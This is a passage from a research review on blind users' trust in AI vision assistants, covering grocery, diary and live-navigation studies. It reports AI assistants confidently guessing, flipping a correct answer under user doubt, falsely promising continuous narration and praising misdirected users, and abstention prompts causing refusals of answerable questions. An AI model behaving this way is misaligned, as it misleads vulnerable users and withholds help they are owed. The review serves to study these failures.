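The people in the grocery study often did not check their apps at home, but *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would catch errors if they did. Its 12 blind participants used AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot to analyse or format spreadsheets, and all of them checked the results. They inspected cells with a screen reader, asked the same assistant follow-up questions, or drew on what they already knew of the data, and nine passed the output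 to a different AI.

The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them visual, such as a missing chart or the wrong colour in a cell. Participants missed about half of the visual errors. Agreement between two AI systems sometimes gave them false confidence, because different models can make the same mistake. So a second app is a weaker non-visual check than it appears, even when it comes from another company.

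These participants said they never fully trusted AI. The 15 blind people in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) were not especially trusting either, rating the reliability of AI descriptions at only 4.56 out of 7. Being sceptical of AI in general does not enable a person to identify which of ten answers is wrong.

In several of these studies, participants detected about half of the errors, but that rate depends on which errors the software made. An experiment using only Coca-Cola and Diet Coke would surely have produced a rate lower than 49%, and one using only broth and tomatoes a higher one.

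### Judging longer answers

Current assistants reply in sentences, which may include reasons, extra details and statements of uncertainty. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how blind people judge such replies in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*. They took 600 photographs with questions from blind users and collected answers from six models and from people experienced in describing images. In 230 of the 600 cases, most of the crowd workers who originally answered had marked the question unanswerable, often because the picture was blurred or did not show the object.

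Twenty blind and low-vision people, 16 of them totally blind, and 20 sighted people then rated a sample of the answers from the human describers and two models, GPT-4V and an early Gemini. Some blind raters also heard a short description of the picture, and some sighted raters saw the picture itself.

Blind raters gave the answers an average plausibility score of 0.84 out of 1, whatever the source. Sighted raters who could see the picture scored Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness than the others. GPT-4V also scored higher in an automatic comparison with the crowd workers' answers, at 0.76 against 0.63. The blind raters' scores therefore did not reflect a real difference in quality.

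Part of this is unsurprising, because only the sighted raters could check the answers against the picture. They also judged whether answers were correct, while the blind raters judged whether they were plausible. A fairer comparison is with sighted people who did not see the picture. Blind raters still tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than this group did, which differs from the dictation result. One possible reason is that both groups had the same knowledge of the right answer in dictation, whereas judging an unseen photograph depends on what a person expects photographs to contain. MacLeod and colleagues found in 2017 that blind people often fill in details to make an odd description fit instead of suspecting an error.

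In interviews, the blind raters said that extensive detail made answers from GPT-4V and the human describers seem more correct. Those answers also expressed doubt about blurred pictures more often than Gemini's did, which reduced the raters' trust. Gemini's answers were brief but rarely expressed doubt, so raters trusted them too. For example, a user asked for the expiry date on a packet of non-dairy cheese. GPT-4V replied that the picture was too blurred to read, and the human describer could not see a date, but Gemini gave the date as 06 05 2023. A blind user has more reason to believe Gemini's reply than to question it, unless she knows how often Gemini guesses.

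These ratings measure trust, not reliance: someone can find a date plausible and still ask a neighbour before eating the cheese.

### Telling models to abstain

Huh and colleagues then tried to reduce such guesses by changing the prompt. They explained to the models that a question is unanswerable if the picture is too blurred, dark or badly framed, or does not show the thing in question, and told them not to answer in those cases. The table gives results for three of the six models. The second column is an approximation calculated from the published precision and recall figures.

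| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, before and after | Answerable questions declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82%, then 88% | 26%, then 36% |
| Gemini | 14%, then 51% | 2%, then 17% |
| LLaVA (open) | 14%, then 74% | 2%, then 20% |

The instruction greatly reduced guessing by the two models that had rarely declined, but all three also refused more questions that they could have answered. Signal detection can be applied to the models by treating declining an unanswerable question as equivalent to rejecting a wrong label. Calculated this way from these figures, sensitivity rose from about 0.9 to 1.5 for LLaVA but barely changed for GPT-4V (about 1.6 to 1.5) and Gemini (about 0.9 to 1.0). The instruction mostly made GPT-4V and Gemini decline more often, without making them much better at recognising a bad picture.

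The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so a developer would need to repeat the test on a current one. The human describers also answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd workers had marked unanswerable, so the test counted some refusals as correct even though an expert could have answered the question.

This part of the study did not test whether blind people made better decisions with the more cautious models. The interviews suggest that users may come to trust an assistant that guesses more than one that admits doubt. In the grocery study, however, people responded to "Don't know" by taking another picture, which is what a designer would want.

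### From the kitchen table to the street

Participants in the grocery study sat beside the products and could pick them up, shake them and take as long as they liked. A traveller usually has less evidence about a bus number or a car, so her sensitivity to AI errors is likely to be lower.

The researchers also asked participants for a judgement after every label, which reminded them to look for errors. People rarely do this in ordinary use. About one label in four was wrong, so participants had more reason for suspicion than most apps now give their users. Both features probably made them catch more errors than they would have at home. The lack of danger may have had the opposite effect, since people may try harder to check an answer when a mistake could hurt them.

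Including people with some sight could raise the figure further. One legally blind participant in the grocery study used her remaining vision as well as touch to judge the labels. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), people with low vision walked outdoors with a phone app that highlighted objects on the screen. All noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. Several worked out when the app was likely to fail, and one learned that it was more accurate when she held the phone still. Hong and Kacorri's 49% is an average over people with and without usable sight. Only three of their participants were totally blind, too few for a separate figure to mean much.

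No published experiment appears to have given blind people deliberately wrong AI guidance while they walked and recorded whether they noticed. The closest is *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), in which six blind people walked through a museum with a guide robot over three weeks. The researchers placed a different obstacle on the route each week, but they did not add errors to the robot's guidance, so the study does not measure how often a walker would catch a wrong instruction.

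Researchers could run the missing experiment safely indoors, with an instructor walking alongside participants. A phone could direct participants to a series of doors but sometimes send them towards a blank wall, or describe a corridor as clear when a soft barrier blocked it. Participants would also need to walk comparable routes with only a cane or dog, so that researchers could tell over-reliance from sensible use.

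## Evidence from everyday use and from travel with live AI

Diary and interview studies show which questions blind people choose to ask a phone, which answers they check, and where they refuse to use it. In a laboratory, the experimenter makes most of those choices for them. But these studies cannot replace the missing experiment, because the researchers don't deliberately introduce errors to see who notices.

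### High trust ratings and many wrong answers

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people the VisionPal app for two weeks each in late 2024. The app worked much like Seeing AI. Users took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description from GPT-4o, and could then ask follow-up questions. After each use, they answered a short survey on how much they trusted the information. The researchers collected 551 entries and compared the app's replies with the photographs.

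About 92% of the opening descriptions contained nothing false, but the follow-up answers were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from their photographs. Of the replies, 22.2% contained false information, and in another 10.8% the model declined to answer. Among the 468 questions it did answer, about 26% of the replies were at least partly false.

The AI did worst on text, which people asked about most. Of its 118 answers about text and graphics, 54 included something false, such as a wrong cooking time, address or medicine dose. These errors were hard to notice because a wrong dose of 100 mg sounds as plausible as the correct 200 mg.

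Yet the average trust rating was 3.76 out of 5, where 4 meant "trustworthy". Participants chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey. Unless the false answers were concentrated in a few conversations, participants must have given many of them a rating of 3 or more.

The low ratings typically came from participants who could check the answer straight away. One asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see it. Without the friend, the participant might have given the same answer a 4. If people lower their trust only when they catch an error, they will trust a phone most on the tasks where its errors are hardest to catch, which would be dangerous at a kerb.

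These ratings do not establish over-reliance, and the researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. Each rating covered both the opening description, which was usually right, and the answers that followed. Models newer than GPT-4o probably misread fewer labels.

The ratings also rose, as they should have, when the technology improved. An earlier diary study by the same team used captioning software that predated language models, and only 32% of its descriptions earned full marks for accuracy. Participants were often sceptical, and their average trust was 2.43 on a four-point scale. People seem to have noticed that descriptions had become much better, but they had less chance to notice how often the follow-up answers were wrong.

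### What people ask a phone, and what they avoid

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 blind people to use Be My AI for ten days. Of the 363 exchanges that participants shared, 88% took place in familiar surroundings, 81% indoors and 85% when the person was not in a hurry. Fewer than one in ten included a question about where something was or which way to turn. The app's terms of service state that it is not a mobility aid, but some people used it as one. In about 2.5% of the VisionPal diary entries, the participant was trying to find their way, and one participant tried the app on a crossing light.

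Participants in the Be My AI study generally trusted the app less for locating things than for other tasks. One was willing to use it alone in an unfamiliar area by day but not at night. Another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path. A third would not use it on the street because it would take her attention away from her surroundings, an objection that would apply even if the app were never wrong.

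People also weigh the social consequences of an error. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2017 study by Abdolrahmani and colleagues of blind people's reactions to errors in indoor navigation. Blind people accepted errors that carried little risk but not ones that could lead to social stigma, such as a wrong label on a men's or women's toilet. They planned to deal with such errors by asking sighted people and using their mobility skills. In the calculation, *L* therefore includes embarrassment as well as physical harm, and for many people walking into the wrong toilet is far worse than walking into the wrong shop. A traveller who stops to confirm a toilet sign is not necessarily relying on her phone too little, even if there is no risk of a collision.

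Alharbi's team interviewed 26 blind people in 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, the only app in the study then built on a language model. Participants avoided tasks where errors were likely and hard to check, such as finding a dropped object or looking for stains on clothes. This caution rules out some of the tasks where a camera could add the most to what people learn by touch. Someone who lives alone and has no helper to call must choose between an imperfect answer about a stain and no answer. If she would have worn the shirt anyway, she loses almost nothing by asking the app, and refusing to ask may be under-reliance.

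### How users check the answers

A check is most useful when it can't fail for the same reason as the AI. One of Alharbi's participants, who worked in a school, asked Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone so that family could call in an emergency. The participant then called the number and reached the school counsellor instead. The call revealed the mistake because a misread number would not ring the right phone.

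People in the same interviews also used sound and touch to check. One person shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes. Another heard an app identify a package as a possible ice pop, felt the cellophane wrapping, and knew that it was corn on the cob. Some people could correct text from context, as when an app read the "dot com" in a web address as "dot corn". These checks take seconds and need no equipment, but they depend on the person already knowing roughly what the right answer should be.

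Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who had developed similar routines. One scanned a product's barcode first and then checked whether the AI's description matched it. A barcode identifies the product without guessing from a picture, so a match is good evidence that the AI has recognised the product correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the AI has read the expiry date correctly, because the barcodes on most groceries do not include one.

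Another of the six took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if the AI repeated it three times. Suppose the AI misreads one photograph in five and its errors are independent. The chance that it misreads three in a row is then:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is less than 1%, even without requiring the three wrong answers to match. But the errors are independent only if something about each photograph caused them, such as glare or a shaking hand. If the model confuses two brands because their packaging is similar, it may make the same mistake in every picture. Asking again about the same photograph is an even weaker check. One participant in the Be My AI study did this with colours and trusted an answer that stayed the same. A consistent answer can still be wrong, though. An older version of Claude repeated its wrong count of chairs 100 times out of 100.

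Switching between apps helps only partly. One of Alharbi's participants tried two apps in the same room, and one described a clock while the other described a hat. The disagreement was a warning that at least one app was wrong, but it didn't show which. Agreement would have been less informative than it seemed, as people checking AI-edited spreadsheets found.

Many participants found sighted people the most reliable check and often saved their help for important questions. In Sakib and colleagues' interviews, one participant would give up on an app that behaved oddly with money or a document and call a human volunteer. Sighted help can also improve decisions that a blind person later makes alone. One of Alharbi's participants went through some of an app's readings with a sighted partner and learned that it did badly with colourful packaging. This helped the participant judge when to trust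 the app, including when the partner was out.

### Scepticism and its limits

Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 blind people who used AI tools. They found that participants were routinely sceptical of human helpers as well as software. Participants assumed that an answer would contain errors and looked for the parts they could still use. One man used AI to choose photographs to share online. It sometimes named the wrong kind of tree, but he only needed to know whether the picture showed scenery or people.

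Users can actively check an app's answers and still miss errors. Abdolrahmani, who is blind, tested Be My AI on the control panel of a radiator. He switched buttons on and off, reworded his questions, and listened for whether the app's descriptions reflected the changes. He learned that some details were wrong only when he later checked with his partner. The app had described a green power button when the button was not lit. He had been more thorough than most users would be, but he could not verify a light by touch or by asking the app again.

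Interviews may also make people seem more careful than they are, because participants can't report accepting errors they never noticed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could compare some of the AI's answers with the photographs. Most participants who noticed errors did so because an answer contradicted what they already knew. One, for example, was told that her salad had expired in February 2024. A few participants accepted wrong answers, usually about complicated layouts such as a microwave's control panel or the knobs on a washing machine.

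One participant in that study assumed the app would report only what was printed on a package and not invent anything. Another, a first-time user of this kind of app, trusted it easily because of the results she was getting. People who are habitually sceptical of these apps may therefore be those who have already caught a few errors. If so, beginners are at greater risk, and studies that recruit experienced users will underestimate how much blind people in general over-rely on these apps.

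### Blaming the photograph for the model's mistake

Sakib's team noticed that participants often blamed themselves when an app was wrong, which the researchers call a self-blame bias. One participant explained it as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that if she had the lighting or distance wrong, the AI could not tell her what the object was. The evidence is thin because it comes from only six interviews, but some of Alharbi's participants also wondered whether their aim was the real problem.

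Users who blamed their own camera work for errors were sometimes right. Blur, glare and bad framing make models less accurate, and a better picture may get a better answer. The interviews alone cannot show whether the camera work or the model caused a particular error. Sometimes both did, as in the VisionPal diaries, where GPT-4o often gave a confident answer when the text in a poor photograph was unreadable. It should have asked for another photograph.

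Self-blame matters for trust calibration because it leads users to overestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose a user takes 100 photographs, of which 10 are too blurred to read. The model misreads all 10, as well as 10 of the 90 sharp ones. If she blames her camera work for all 20 errors, she will expect no errors once she learns to aim well, but the model will still be wrong about one time in nine. Better camera skills would then make her trust less accurate, unless she also learned that the model sometimes misreads sharp pictures.

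### Walking with a live assistant

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, eight people used ChatGPT to find an umbrella in a room, look for stairs or a lift, reach a sheltered bench outdoors, and describe their surroundings to a driver coming to collect them. Two researchers walked with them and stepped in when necessary. ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one participant there was a staircase behind her when there was none, and told another, who was facing a wooden door, that the lift should be behind the door.

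When she asked how it knew, ChatGPT replied that it had assumed so from typical building layouts. This useful answer showed that the camera had provided no evidence of a lift. Travellers might sometimes expose a guess by asking what the camera shows, though a model can also describe things that are not in the image.

Asking "Are you sure?" is riskier. One participant held two bottles of spray, which ChatGPT correctly identified as ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether the scent was peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and said that the label read peppermint citrus. One of Sakib's participants liked that he or she could question an AI's description of a shirt as red and be told that it was really maroon. Maroon may have been right, but a model that changes its answer whenever a user doubts it would have done so even if the shirt had been red. At a kerb, "It's clear, isn't it?" would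 be a particularly bad question, because it invites the answer the traveller hopes for.

The most serious problem was that ChatGPT stayed silent when participants expected it to speak. One participant asked it to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle, and it agreed. He turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. Others asked it to mention obstacles or signs as they walked. Several asked whether it could describe things continuously, and it said it could, but it spoke only when they asked another question.

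These participants soon stopped relying on the promise. One panned the camera around the room, heard no new description, and concluded that ChatGPT was lying to him. Another asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times until she found it. In corridors, people with canes seldom asked about obstacles the cane could find, and asked about signs and lifts instead. In rooms, they felt their way along walls and tables. A woman with some sight could not see the glass doors that ChatGPT described, but she could see the bright area it told her to head for. She also listened for people coming in, so she could check the advice as she went, and she reached the entrance.

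ChatGPT also told participants that they were doing well when it had misdirected them. One participant worried that it might tell someone to keep going just as she was about to step off an edge. OpenAI displays a warning not to use the video mode for live navigation or safety decisions, but the warning disappeared quickly and was inaccessible to screen readers.

In *Check Now, Can You See It?*, Zeidieh and Seo (2025) report on their own use of four live assistants. Both researchers have very limited sight, formal orientation and mobility training, and experience with guide dogs. On a university campus in Illinois, they used ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta's glasses to look for a particular building, a recycling bin and a bus on a particular route. They got reliable results by telling the assistant in advance what they were looking for, stopping, pointing the camera slightly upwards, and saying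 a phrase such as "check now". When they kept walking, the assistants sometimes described what the camera had shown moments earlier.

They also held a hand in front of the camera and asked what they were pointing at. This sometimes worked, but the assistants could send them the wrong way, and one told them firmly but wrongly that a lift was behind some rubbish bins. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most accurate answers, while Meta's glasses were the easiest to use with a cane or dog because they left both hands free.

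The two users were experts who practised together for six months, so they are not typical, and the assistants have improved since. Their routine of stopping, aiming and asking still shows which tasks suit a live assistant. It works for finding a stationary object such as a recycling bin, but not for avoiding a moving car, because the traveller has to stop and aim first.

A traveller's own check can also mislead her. *NaviNote* (2026) describes a test of an app that guides blind people to places with speech and beeps. One participant mistook a similar object nearby for the destination and stopped following the instructions. This may have been a reasonable decision at the time, because touching something that matches the description is usually good evidence of having arrived. The instructions were not always right either, and another participant ended up about two metres short because the phone's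 tracking had drifted.

Previewing a route at home removes the time pressure. SceneScout, a prototype that Jain, Findlater and Gleason described in 2025, uses street-level photographs to describe walking routes to blind people. The researchers judged 72% of its descriptions accurate, but the errors could be subtle and plausible. A traveller who hears at home that a bus stop has a shelter has time to ask someone, and can check with her cane when she arrives. The photographs don't show changes made since they were taken, such as a dug-up pavement.

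### Telling caution from under-reliance

The table lists some of the behaviour in these studies, with the information that would settle whether each case was caution, over-reliance or under-reliance.

| Behaviour | At first sight | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong reading of a microwave panel | Over-reliance | Whether the panel had raised marks or a helper was available |
| Trusting an app to report whether a pavement is clear | Over-reliance | Whether the traveller keeps sweeping her cane |
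| Asking about signs but leaving obstacles to the cane | Caution | Whether the conversation distracts her from traffic |
| Refusing to use an app on the street | Under-reliance | How well she can manage that street without it |
| Never asking an app about stains | Under-reliance | Whether she has someone else to ask |

Suppose a phone reports a pedestrian signal on the corner, and a traveller does not believe it until she has found the pole and touched the button. The check is reasonable because it takes only a few seconds, and some signals also vibrate or tick when it is time to walk, so touching the signal gives her better information than the photograph could. It would become under-reliance if she wandered around a busy junction looking for the pole when a helper on a video call could have guided her to it.

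In travel, the studies show clearer signs of caution than of over-reliance. People kept using their canes, stopped believing bad directions, and avoided the street when they thought an app would distract them. The clearest signs of misplaced trust involve labels, dials and control panels. Under-reliance is hardest to see, because diaries don't record the shops people never visited or the signs they never asked about. One participant in the ChatGPT study concluded that she would not use such assistants as they then were. That was reasonable given the directions she had received, but it may not remain so if better models appear and she never tries them.

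### How high ratings and careful behaviour can coexist

The average trust rating depends on what people choose to ask. Suppose a woman asks her phone 95 questions about tins, clothes and letters and rates her trust in each answer 4 out of 5. She then asks five questions about traffic and rates each answer 1. Her average is 3.85, slightly higher than the average in the VisionPal study, although she does not trust the phone at the kerb at all. If she never asks about traffic, her average rises to 4.

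Trust is also safer when the traveller has a good fallback. A traveller who keeps sweeping her cane can rate a description of the pavement as trustworthy and still find the step that it left out. Her rating may mean only that the description was worth hearing. The same rating would be much more worrying from someone who had stopped using her cane, but a survey that asks only about trust does not show which of them gave it.

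Politeness may raise the figures too. When the researchers in the Be My AI study taught participants to give one-word feedback, eight participants told the app that its answer was helpful or great, although some had not found it helpful enough. One could not find the door from the app's answers alone. The researchers suspected that people wanted to be positive about a technology they were testing.

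The false answers in the VisionPal diaries remain a concern despite this evidence. A traveller may check answers whenever she can and still put too much trust in those she has no way to check. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to record whether she checked each answer, what she did next, and what she could have learned from her cane, dog, hearing or a helper.

### Injuries and near misses

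No published report appears to document an injury to a blind traveller who followed a vision-language model's advice. The mishaps in the diaries and interviews are less serious. GPT-4o misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Seeing AI mistook a packet of macaroni cheese for a hot pie, and one of Tang and colleagues' participants discovered the error just before microwaving the packet.

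The lack of reported injuries is some evidence against a very high rate of serious accidents. Be My Eyes alone reports more than a million blind and low-vision users, and if its AI were regularly leading them into traffic, families, journalists or blind people's organisations would probably have noticed. But nobody knows how many of those users have crossed a road on an AI's advice. If very few have, the technology could be dangerous for crossing roads without having caused a known injury.

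Research trials are far too small to fill the gap. If each crossing carries an independent risk *r* of injury, the chance of completing *n* crossings without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that an accident-free trial leaves plausible, which is approximately:

*r* = 3 / *n*

A trial with 500 crossings and no injuries would still be compatible with an injury about every 170 crossings. At that rate, someone who crossed two roads a day would expect to be hurt about four times a year. Showing that the risk is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 crossings without an injury.

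Few trials collect such data. According to a 2023 review by Gamage and colleagues, which Alharbi and colleagues cite, 82% of studies of smart aids for people with visual impairments did not involve blind people. When blind people do take part, researchers rightly intervene before anyone gets hurt. A trial with two researchers at the participant's side can record bad directions, but its injury rate is weak evidence of what would happen if she were alone.

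Ordinary accident records are also weak evidence, because they rarely show whether a pedestrian could see, let alone what her phone had just described, and they omit near misses. More cases may go unreported because users blame themselves. Someone who trips over a kerb missing from her phone's description may decide that she aimed the camera badly, or remember that using the app for mobility was against the terms of service, and report nothing.

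App companies could learn more from their own records, if users agreed. A report button that saved the last image and reply would let investigators see whether the camera had missed the hazard or the model had failed to mention it. Users could also report near misses, which are likely to be much more common than injuries and would reveal dangerous errors sooner. Travellers could not report errors they never noticed, and the company could calculate a rate only if it also knew how often people had asked about roads and arrived safely.

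## Experiments on showing uncertainty to blind users

Blind users miss many of an app's errors, so marking the answers most likely to be wrong would help them. The app could describe its uncertainty in words, give a percentage, report whether several models agree, or decline to answer. The main experiments with blind people used still pictures, and participants did not have to walk while listening.

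### Stressing the chance of error

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first watched six people with little or no light perception go through 14 tweets, each with a picture and a caption written by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that captions could be wrong and explained that some would begin with a phrase showing how confident the software was.

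In one tweet, Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that the country's best days were behind it. The picture showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the tweet and caption by imagining that the skateboarder was an old man. She had told the researchers that she trusted captions only 50% and usually checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it. Yet she thought she would probably have shared this one as a photograph of a skateboarder.

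That caption had begun with a warning of low confidence, which was correct but had no effect on her. Other participants also noticed these phrases but made little use of them. One found them funny, and another thought they were the least useful part of the caption because most people already understood that a computer had written it.

MacLeod's team then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users, who rated captions for ten tweets. Some participants heard how likely each caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others heard how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Half of the versions used percentages and half used words.

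When a caption did not fit its tweet, people who heard the chance of error trusted it less (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When the caption fitted, trust did not differ, and people who heard the chance of error found it slightly more helpful. Whether the chance was given as a percentage or in words made no significant difference. Trust in the captions as a whole averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not depend on the wording.

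The wording lowered trust in the odd captions and left trust in the others unchanged. This looks like better trust calibration, but the effect depended on whether a caption fitted its tweet, not whether it was accurate. Among the captions that fitted, one described two otters as a swimming bear, and another described pasta with pesto and basil as a plate of food with broccoli. A reminder that the software may be wrong seems to make people rely more on their own expectations. That helps them doubt a caption about a skateboarder in a political tweet, but a traveller on a quiet street already expects the road to be clear, so the reminder may not make them doubt a false "the road is clear".

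The worded versions also differed in strength. At the lowest confidence level, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". The second phrase expresses much more doubt, so the experiment did not purely compare two ways of describing the same risk. The published statistics also imply that the analysis treated about 400 ratings from 100 people as independent, so the differences are less certain than the significance tests suggest.

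Wording could not correct a bad confidence score either. The software was 98% confident that a picture of an alligator crossing a golf course showed a horse in a field, so participants in one group heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this".

### Doubt in words

Experiments with the general public have tested how people respond when language models express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, which gave some of them plain answers and others answers that sometimes began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but…").

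First-person hedges made people agree with the search engine less often and answer more questions correctly. A further analysis suggested that people accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers added hedges to randomly chosen answers, both right and wrong, so people could not use the hedges to pick out the errors. They probably did better because the hedges prompted them to check other evidence, such as the sources linked in the answers. A blind traveller who hears "I'm not sure, but the road looks clear" has no links to open. The hedge can still help her if it makes her go back to listening for traffic, but not much on a street where she can't hear traffic reliably.

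Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% for "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 ratings. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for chance to explain.

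"I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt in the chat models' own output. If it makes nearly everyone disregard an answer, it has much the same effect as giving no answer, even when the answer is useful. "Probably the 24" would be a better reply from the earlier phone that read bus numbers correctly 60% of the time than "I'm not sure, maybe it's the 24", because the latter could lead to under-reliance.

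Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges based on the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. Blind users of a camera aid hear every hedge at the speed of the synthetic voice and can't skim past it.

### When the confidence score is wrong

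A percentage is more precise than a phrase, but that precision can do harm if the number is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in each photograph from three options. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

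With accurate confidence scores, the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain fell to 7.2 points when the scores were too high, because people accepted more wrong advice, and to 6.5 when they were too low, because people rejected more correct advice. Only about a quarter of the people shown inflated scores noticed. Making a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion had reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment described earlier, but it did not prevent the inflated scores from misleading people.

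In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall record. About three-quarters of those with miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also came to distrust its correct advice. Their final results did not improve significantly.

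Blind users of a camera aid would usually have less help than this, because nobody tells them after each reading whether it was right. They would have to take the percentage on trust, so a developer who wants an app to speak a percentage should first test it on blurred and badly framed pictures like those its users take.

### Exploring a picture by touch

ImageExplorer, an app from the University of Michigan, lets blind people question a caption by exploring the picture. Its lead researcher, Anhong Guo, explains in the university's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls* that captions often contain errors, which blind people cannot debug because they cannot see the image. The app gives an overview, then lets users move a finger over the screen to hear what is in each part of the picture. According to the university, a second layer gives details of an object,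 such as its parts, with audio cues to guide the finger.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports that blind participants in the ImageExplorer experiment became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored images by touch than when they read captions. This is probably because exploring can reveal contradictions, such as when a caption describes a skateboarder but the user's finger finds a stage and a crowd.

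However, exploring a photograph on a touchscreen does not let the user check what is there as she could by touching a real door, because every label comes from software that has analysed the same photograph. ImageExplorer combines several AI tools, so one may expose another's mistake, but if all of them miss a kerb, she cannot discover it by touching the screen.

Touch exploration also takes effort. Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) built *ImageAssist*, a set of tools meant to make it easier, including a menu of the areas in a picture and a beacon that guides the finger to the chosen one. These tools could help someone at home decide whether to share a photograph, but a traveller would have to stop to use them, because one hand is holding a cane or a dog's harness and exploring the screen would take up the other.

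### Comparing nine descriptions

Some blind users already run a picture through several apps and compare the answers. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a prototype that makes this comparison for them. They tested it by video call with 15 regular users of AI descriptions, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception.

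The researchers chose nine pictures they expected to be hard for models. Three involved tasks that models do badly, such as reading a map; three had poor image quality; and three called for an opinion, such as whether a room's decor matched. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every picture three times, giving nine descriptions per picture.

Each participant received one description for three of the pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a merged version for the rest. To make the merged version, Gemini 2.5 Pro split the nine descriptions into small factual claims and grouped the claims about the same thing. It then wrote a long description that listed the alternatives together, such as a table top of marble, glass or wood. It also wrote a short summary of where the models' descriptions matched, where they conflicted, and which details appeared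 in only some of them.

Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed unreliable, and then rated how reliable the description was. A claim counted as unreliable if it was wrong, if the picture could not confirm it, or if it was an opinion.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged, per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
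| Correct flags, all pictures | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False flags, all pictures | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The first row also includes opinions and a few irrelevant remarks, which the researchers did not score as correct or false.

When participants had a single description, they most often flagged a claim because it lacked detail, and sometimes because its language was tentative. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was one of the descriptions with the most errors in the study. When participants had several descriptions, they based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies.

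The merged version helped most with the poor-quality pictures. Participants made 49 correct flags and 4 false ones with it, compared with 11 correct and 3 false with a single description. This is encouraging because blind people often can't tell that a photograph is blurred or badly framed.

Fourteen of the 15 participants also preferred hearing the differences to hearing a single description, and 11 ranked the short summary first. By contrast, sighted people gave their lowest ratings to the most effective of the designs that made them think before accepting an AI's advice. The list of nine descriptions was much less popular than the summary because screen-reader users had to remember each description while listening to the next.

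### Better calibration or only less trust

Participants made five times as many correct flags with the merged version as with the single description, and the share of flags that were correct did not fall. That share should have fallen if the extra descriptions had simply made participants suspicious of everything, so participants were using the disagreements to find doubtful claims. The apparent rise in the share from 78% to 88% could be due to chance, because the 78% figure comes from only 23 flags.

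Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so participants had more to find, and the fivefold rise does not mean that they caught five times the share of errors. Chen and colleagues' counts cover only what participants flagged. Calculating the share caught, and with it the sensitivity *d′* used for the grocery study, would also require the number of unreliable claims in each version.

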